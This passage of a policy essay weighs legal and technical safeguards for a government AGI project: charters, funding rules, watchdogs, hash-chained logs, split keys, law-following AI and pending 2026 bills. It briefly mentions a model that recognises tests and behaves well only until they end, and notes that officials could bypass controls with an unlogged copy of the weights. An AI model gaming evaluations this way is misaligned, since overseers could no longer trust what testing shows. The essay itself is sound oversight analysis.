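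A charter would fail if government lawyers secretly read exceptions into it, as Yoo did with FISA in 2001. Congress could state that the charter applies in wartime and binds White House staff, whom the Boland Amendments arguably did not cover. Congress would also have to rule out secret changes. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) notes that the bill's classified list of authorized spending "has the legal status of public law." Congress could use a similar document to permit something the public charter forbids. Publishing the charter would hardly slow the project, but it would reveal to rivals what the American system may not do.

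The charter could expire every two years unless Congress renewed it. An expiry date helped end the bulk collection of telephone records in 2015, but when Section 702 lapsed in 2026, existing court orders stayed in force. An AGI project would face a similar problem, because a trained model still works after the law authorizing it lapses. The charter would need to require officials to stop running the model within weeks of expiry and give its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to another body. Two years is a long time in AI, so Congress could also require a separate vote before the project trained a much larger model. The risk of a lapse would make it harder for contractors to plan, and supporters would warn before every vote that a lapse would help China.

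### Telling Congress, and paying only through Congress

One check could require officials to tell every member of both intelligence committees about a new use of the system before it begins. Under STELLARWIND, officials at first told only four members, and Senator Jay Rockefeller could not ask his staff for help. The committees would also need engineers with security clearances who could test the system themselves. Former Church Committee staff wrote in a 2015 Brennan Center for Justice report that monitoring existing programs already left members too little time for a comprehensive review.

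The Senate's intelligence bill for 2027 contains a version of this rule. The DNI would have to report any "novel use" of AI to the committees before an agency deployed it, but the DNI would presumably also judge what was novel. Notifying a committee also achieves little if its majority does not want a debate. In May 2026 Ron Wyden proposed two amendments to the bill's classified annex, both about intelligence activities that worried him. Chairman Tom Cotton ruled that Wyden had missed the deadline, and the committee upheld the ruling 9 to 8. Wyden wrote that he had submitted the amendments five days before the meeting and could not recall the committee refusing to consider such an amendment in his more than 25 years as a member.

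Advance notice would delay the project only slightly. The greater drawback is the risk to secrecy, since every additional person who knows about a program could leak it or become a target for foreign spies.

To prevent another Enterprise, Congress could require the project to spend only appropriated money and send all its income to the Treasury. The rule would have to cover companies the government partly owned and count donated computing time as money. It would also keep out private investors. The DNI's fiscal 2027 request for the entire National Intelligence Program was $81.9 billion. An AGI project might cost more than that by itself, and Congress could hardly overlook such a large request.

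Enforcing the ban would require better accounts than the agencies keep now. They have had to produce audited financial statements since 2014, but only one has ever passed without reservations, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). The House bill describes the amount of money missing from the agencies' budget documents as "significant." It would forbid them to conceal financial information from the intelligence committees, according to the House Intelligence Committee (2026). The Senate bill would loosen control over spending by the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites. In limited circumstances, the office could pay for joint work with foreign countries using money that Congress had not appropriated.

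### Published law and a second lawyer

Congress could give the government a deadline of, say, 60 days to publish any legal opinion on what the charter allows, with technical details removed. That would address the kind of secret interpretation given to FISA and Section 215, but a deadline alone might not be enough. The FISA court's March 2026 opinion was still secret in December, months after the official review period had ended. A stronger rule would bar officials from relying on an unpublished opinion, either as permission to act or as a defense in court, but lawyers might then give more of their advice orally or be less candid in writing.

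The choice of agency lawyers also matters. The Senate bill would end Senate confirmation for the general counsels of the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Wyden objected that these lawyers advise on secret and possibly controversial activities.

The FISA court could have a permanent opposing lawyer, who would read every application to use the system on Americans' information, argue against it and appeal if the judge approved it. In 2006 such a lawyer could have raised the problems that the Justice Department left out of its memorandum on telephone records. But a lawyer who knew only what the judges knew would not have discovered that the NSA was breaking the court's rules, so the lawyer would also need engineers and direct access to the system's records. Hearings might delay ordinary cases by several days. In emergencies, the agency could act first and justify itself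 to the judge soon afterward.

### Watchdogs and whistleblowers

President Trump's dismissals of inspectors general and PCLOB members showed how easily a president can remove a watchdog. Congress could allow dismissal only for proven misconduct, but the courts might not enforce that limit. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not protect the single head of an executive agency from dismissal in this way.

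A watchdog within the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditing arm, would be safer, because only Congress can remove the office's head. But the office could only inspect the project and report on it, not stop it, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. The office would also need a guaranteed right of access to the project, since it gave up auditing the CIA in 1962 for lack of access.

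The House bill would instead give law enforcement powers to the inspector general who covers all the intelligence agencies. Christopher Fox, who holds the post, argued that such powers could have been the "missing institutional safeguard in earlier eras of intelligence abuse." They might have stopped the CIA from destroying its interrogation tapes. But they would not have helped an inspector general who did not know about the CIA's prisons, and a president could still dismiss the inspector general.

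The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives employees a legal route to Congress. An employee with an "urgent concern" takes it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the employee can contact the committees directly, but must first notify the agency's head and follow instructions for doing so securely. Later rules forbid reprisals, but employees cannot enforce them in court.

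Whistleblowing has a mixed record. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's telephone call with Ukraine's president. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence did not forward it to Congress on time because the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that it did not qualify as an "urgent concern" under the law. Congress learned of the complaint when the inspector general told the House Intelligence Committee that it existed. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, complained through official channels about a wasteful surveillance program and later talked to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010, then dropped those charges in return for a guilty plea to a misdemeanor.

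The Senate bill would give inspectors general seven days to tell whistleblowers how to approach the committees securely. Wyden welcomed this but noted that some employees fear retaliation if the DNI or the CIA's director sees the details of their complaints. His amendment for stronger protections failed 8 to 9. An AGI project's employees and contractors would be safer if they could go directly to cleared committee staff without telling the agency, though some would bring mistaken complaints and more people would handle secrets. Even a good channel would matter less as AI systems replaced the employees who might use it.

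### Which agency should have it

Putting the project in a civilian agency would avoid the NSA's conflict between protecting communications and breaking codes, and would involve congressional committees less used to secrecy. Congress has considered having civilian agencies test private models. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to run mandatory tests (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill to write the Commerce Department's testing center into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

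But a civilian agency can be just as secretive. The Energy Department, for example, designs nuclear weapons. And even if a civilian agency ran the project, an intelligence agency would probably still vet its staff.

Congress could also split the work, so that one agency trained the models, another kept the weights and a third approved sensitive uses. Nuclear weapons are a precedent. From 1947 the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept the country's atomic bombs, and the armed forces had to obtain them from it. Military leaders argued that a handover would take too long in a war, and by the early 1960s the armed forces held most of the weapons. An AGI project would face the same pressure for speed. Dividing it would also give foreign spies more targets. The separate agencies would still answer to one president, although more officials would have to go along with an illegal order.

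### Logs, keys and hidden loyalties

Engineers can make a log that nobody can secretly alter. The computer calculates a short fingerprint from each entry and the previous entry's fingerprint, so changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. The project would send its latest fingerprint to a court or to Congress's auditors every hour. The recipients would learn nothing about the log's contents, but could later prove that someone had edited or deleted a record. With such logs, CIA lawyers could not have rewritten the memo of the 2002 briefing without detection.

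The logs would not help if officials ran the model on a computer that kept none, or if nobody read them. The FBI's uncounted searches show how easily the use of a new tool can go unrecorded despite a rule requiring records. Inspectors would therefore have to keep track of every copy of the weights and every computing center able to run them. The Senate bill would take a small step in this direction by requiring the DNI to review how AI agents identify themselves on intelligence networks and requiring the agencies to track security incidents involving AI.

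The most sensitive uses could require approval from several people. Cryptographers can split a digital key among five people so that any three can use it but two cannot. The project's director, an inspector general and a judge might each hold a part, and without enough parts the system would not remove a model's restrictions or search for large numbers of Americans. In March 2004 Bush renewed STELLARWIND by having the White House counsel sign in place of the attorney general, a substitution that a split key would not allow.

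A president could still replace some of the keyholders, or the keyholders could approve requests without reviewing them, as the Forty Committee did by telephone. Members of Congress probably could not hold keys, because the Constitution does not let them carry out the laws. Each approval might take hours, which is too slow for defending a network during an attack, so the rule should exempt routine defense.

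Hidden loyalties have no close equivalent in the older programs, although the NSA vouched to the FISA court for a system it did not understand. Testers could give a model orders that served its makers but broke the law, and check whether it responded differently when the same orders came from someone else. A separate team could examine the training data, or retrain a smaller version and compare the two. A model that recognized a test might behave well only until the test ended. Officials could also change the model after it had passed, so inspectors would need to confirm that the model in use was the one they had tested. These checks could delay each new model by weeks and would give more people access to the weights.

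### Whose reading of the law?

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter proposed in "Law-Following AI" (*Fordham Law Review*, 2025) that AI agents refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that their argument starts from the ordinary law on people who act for others. An employee who breaks the law for an employer remains responsible, which discourages employers from using employees to commit crimes. An AI system that obeyed any order would remove that protection.

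A system trained this way could have refused to open mail or to write anonymous letters to Martin Luther King. But many of the old disputes were about what the law meant, so someone has to decide whose interpretation the system follows. If it followed the Justice Department's, it would have accepted Yoo's opinion in 2001. If it followed only judges, it would have refused to wiretap without a court order that year, but would have collected everyone's telephone records once the FISA court approved in 2006. If it followed its own interpretation, it could overrule elected officials, and the engineers who trained it would strongly influence its decisions.

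The best compromise may be for the system to follow published statutes and court rulings. If a secret opinion contradicted them, the system would stop and report the conflict to a judge, who could settle it within a day or two. That would not help if judges and legislators had already accepted the secret opinion, and in a real emergency even a short delay could be dangerous.

Existing law may also be too permissive. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts are harmless when a person does them but harmful at an AI system's speed or scale. A police officer may read a public post about a protest, but an AI system could read every such post in the country. Some laws also depend on a person's intent, which is hard to apply to a machine. Finally, an agency could retrain the system to stop refusing. Trump's June 2026 memorandum directs agencies to ensure that companies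 cannot block the AI systems the agencies depend on, and officials might regard a refusal as such a block.

### Evaluators with desks inside

AI companies already let some outsiders test their models before release. METR and Apollo Research, which look for dangerous abilities and behavior in AI models, have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A government project could go further and give outside evaluators permanent desks and access to its systems, much as regulators station examiners inside large banks.

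Resident evaluators could help a government project most by catching problems quickly, since they might notice a dangerous model or a strange pattern of use within days. But AI companies choose their own testers and can presumably stop inviting them, whereas bank examiners have legal powers. Congress would need to choose and pay a government project's evaluators and give them the right to report to the full committees. It would also have to stop the agency from removing them by revoking their security clearances, a decision that courts rarely review. Their computers should be outside the agency's network, given what happened to the Senate staff who investigated the CIA.

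Groups such as METR specialize in testing what models can do, so the team would also need lawyers to judge whether officials were using the models legally. The public would see only part of the team's reports.

The Senate bill would instead have the NSA's AI Security Center offer outside researchers a place to test models before release. That would help companies, but it would not let anyone test the NSA's own systems.

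### An order to list the president's opponents

Suppose the NSA runs the project, and a White House aide tells its director to have the system list the president's most influential domestic opponents, along with their contacts and weaknesses. The charter forbids this, and a law-following system refuses and records the refusal. An order this blunt would probably fail at once.

An experienced aide would more likely ask which Americans foreign governments might be using to stir up unrest. The Army made a similar request to the NSA in 1967. The system might well comply, because catching foreign agents is part of the NSA's work. Staff could also break the job into harmless-looking tasks, such as summarizing posts and ranking speakers by audience. Slotkin's wording would help, but lawyers could argue that any contact with a foreigner gave the agency an "individualized" basis, and that it was not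 monitoring protected speech "solely" for its own sake. If they put this argument in a secret opinion, the aide would have the list before the public could read the opinion 60 days later.

If a search for more than a hundred Americans required a judge's part of the key, the digital lock would most likely stop the search. The judge would ask for evidence about each person, and the opposing lawyer could compare the officials' answers with the logs. To get past the lock, officials would have to lie to the court, which would have a good chance of finding out.

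Officials might label the search as one about foreigners to avoid the judge. The log would still show thousands of American names in the results, and an evaluator who checked a sample each week could find them within the month, whereas MINARET stayed secret for eight years. The evaluator or a worried engineer would then tell the committees, which could cut off the money or refuse to renew the charter. The funding ban and the expiry date would not reveal the order without such a report.

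Officials could get around all of these safeguards by running a second copy of the model on a computer without locks or logs, so tracking the weights and computing centers is as important as any rule about their use. None of the safeguards would be enough if the judge and the committees' majorities also wanted the list.

### What the bills would require of the agencies

The bills before Congress in 2026 would regulate private developers much more than the agencies.

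| Bill | Who must comply | Main AI duties for intelligence agencies | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private developers | Almost none | In House committees |
| AI Guardrails Act | Defense Department, including the NSA | No AI monitoring of people in the US without an individual legal basis | Included in a draft of the Senate defense bill |
| Senate intelligence bill | Intelligence agencies | Report novel uses in advance; review AI used in lethal targeting | Committee approved it 14 to 3 in May |
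| House intelligence bill | Intelligence agencies | Appoint a chief AI officer | Committee approved it in July |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would have to publish safety plans, undergo annual audits and report serious incidents, including risks from models they use only internally. The largest would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier and give that verifier access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the commerce secretary.

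The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) probably wouldn't cover a project inside an agency. It applies to entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce," and its stricter duties apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue, which a secret project without customers would not have. The bill also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so what counts could depend on the government's own view of what is lawful. A contractor that built the model would have more duties, but it could remove national security information from its public reports.

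Under one part of the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an order from the commerce secretary. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new one. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court, and Congress would receive a copy. This would be much better than secretly rejecting models, as the NSA or other officials reportedly have. But it would not stop an official from asking a company for a favor or restricting a model for a different reason, such as export controls.

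Slotkin's bill is the strictest on surveillance, but it covers only the Defense Department. The FBI, the CIA and the DNI's staff could still use AI to monitor Americans. The bill also contains no penalty for illegal monitoring and no duty to report it. Slotkin saw the bill's inclusion in the first draft of the Senate's defense bill as a sign of bipartisan agreement, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*.

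The two intelligence bills cover all the agencies. Their most useful AI provision is the Senate bill's requirement for advance reports. The Senate bill would also narrow the legal definition of intelligence to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, which would make purely domestic work harder to justify. But the bills would also expand the agencies' role in AI. The House version would significantly increase spending on frontier models for intelligence and cyber operations and write a larger role for the NSA's AI Security Center into law.

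Few of these proposals have moved quickly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress sits in January will have to be reintroduced.
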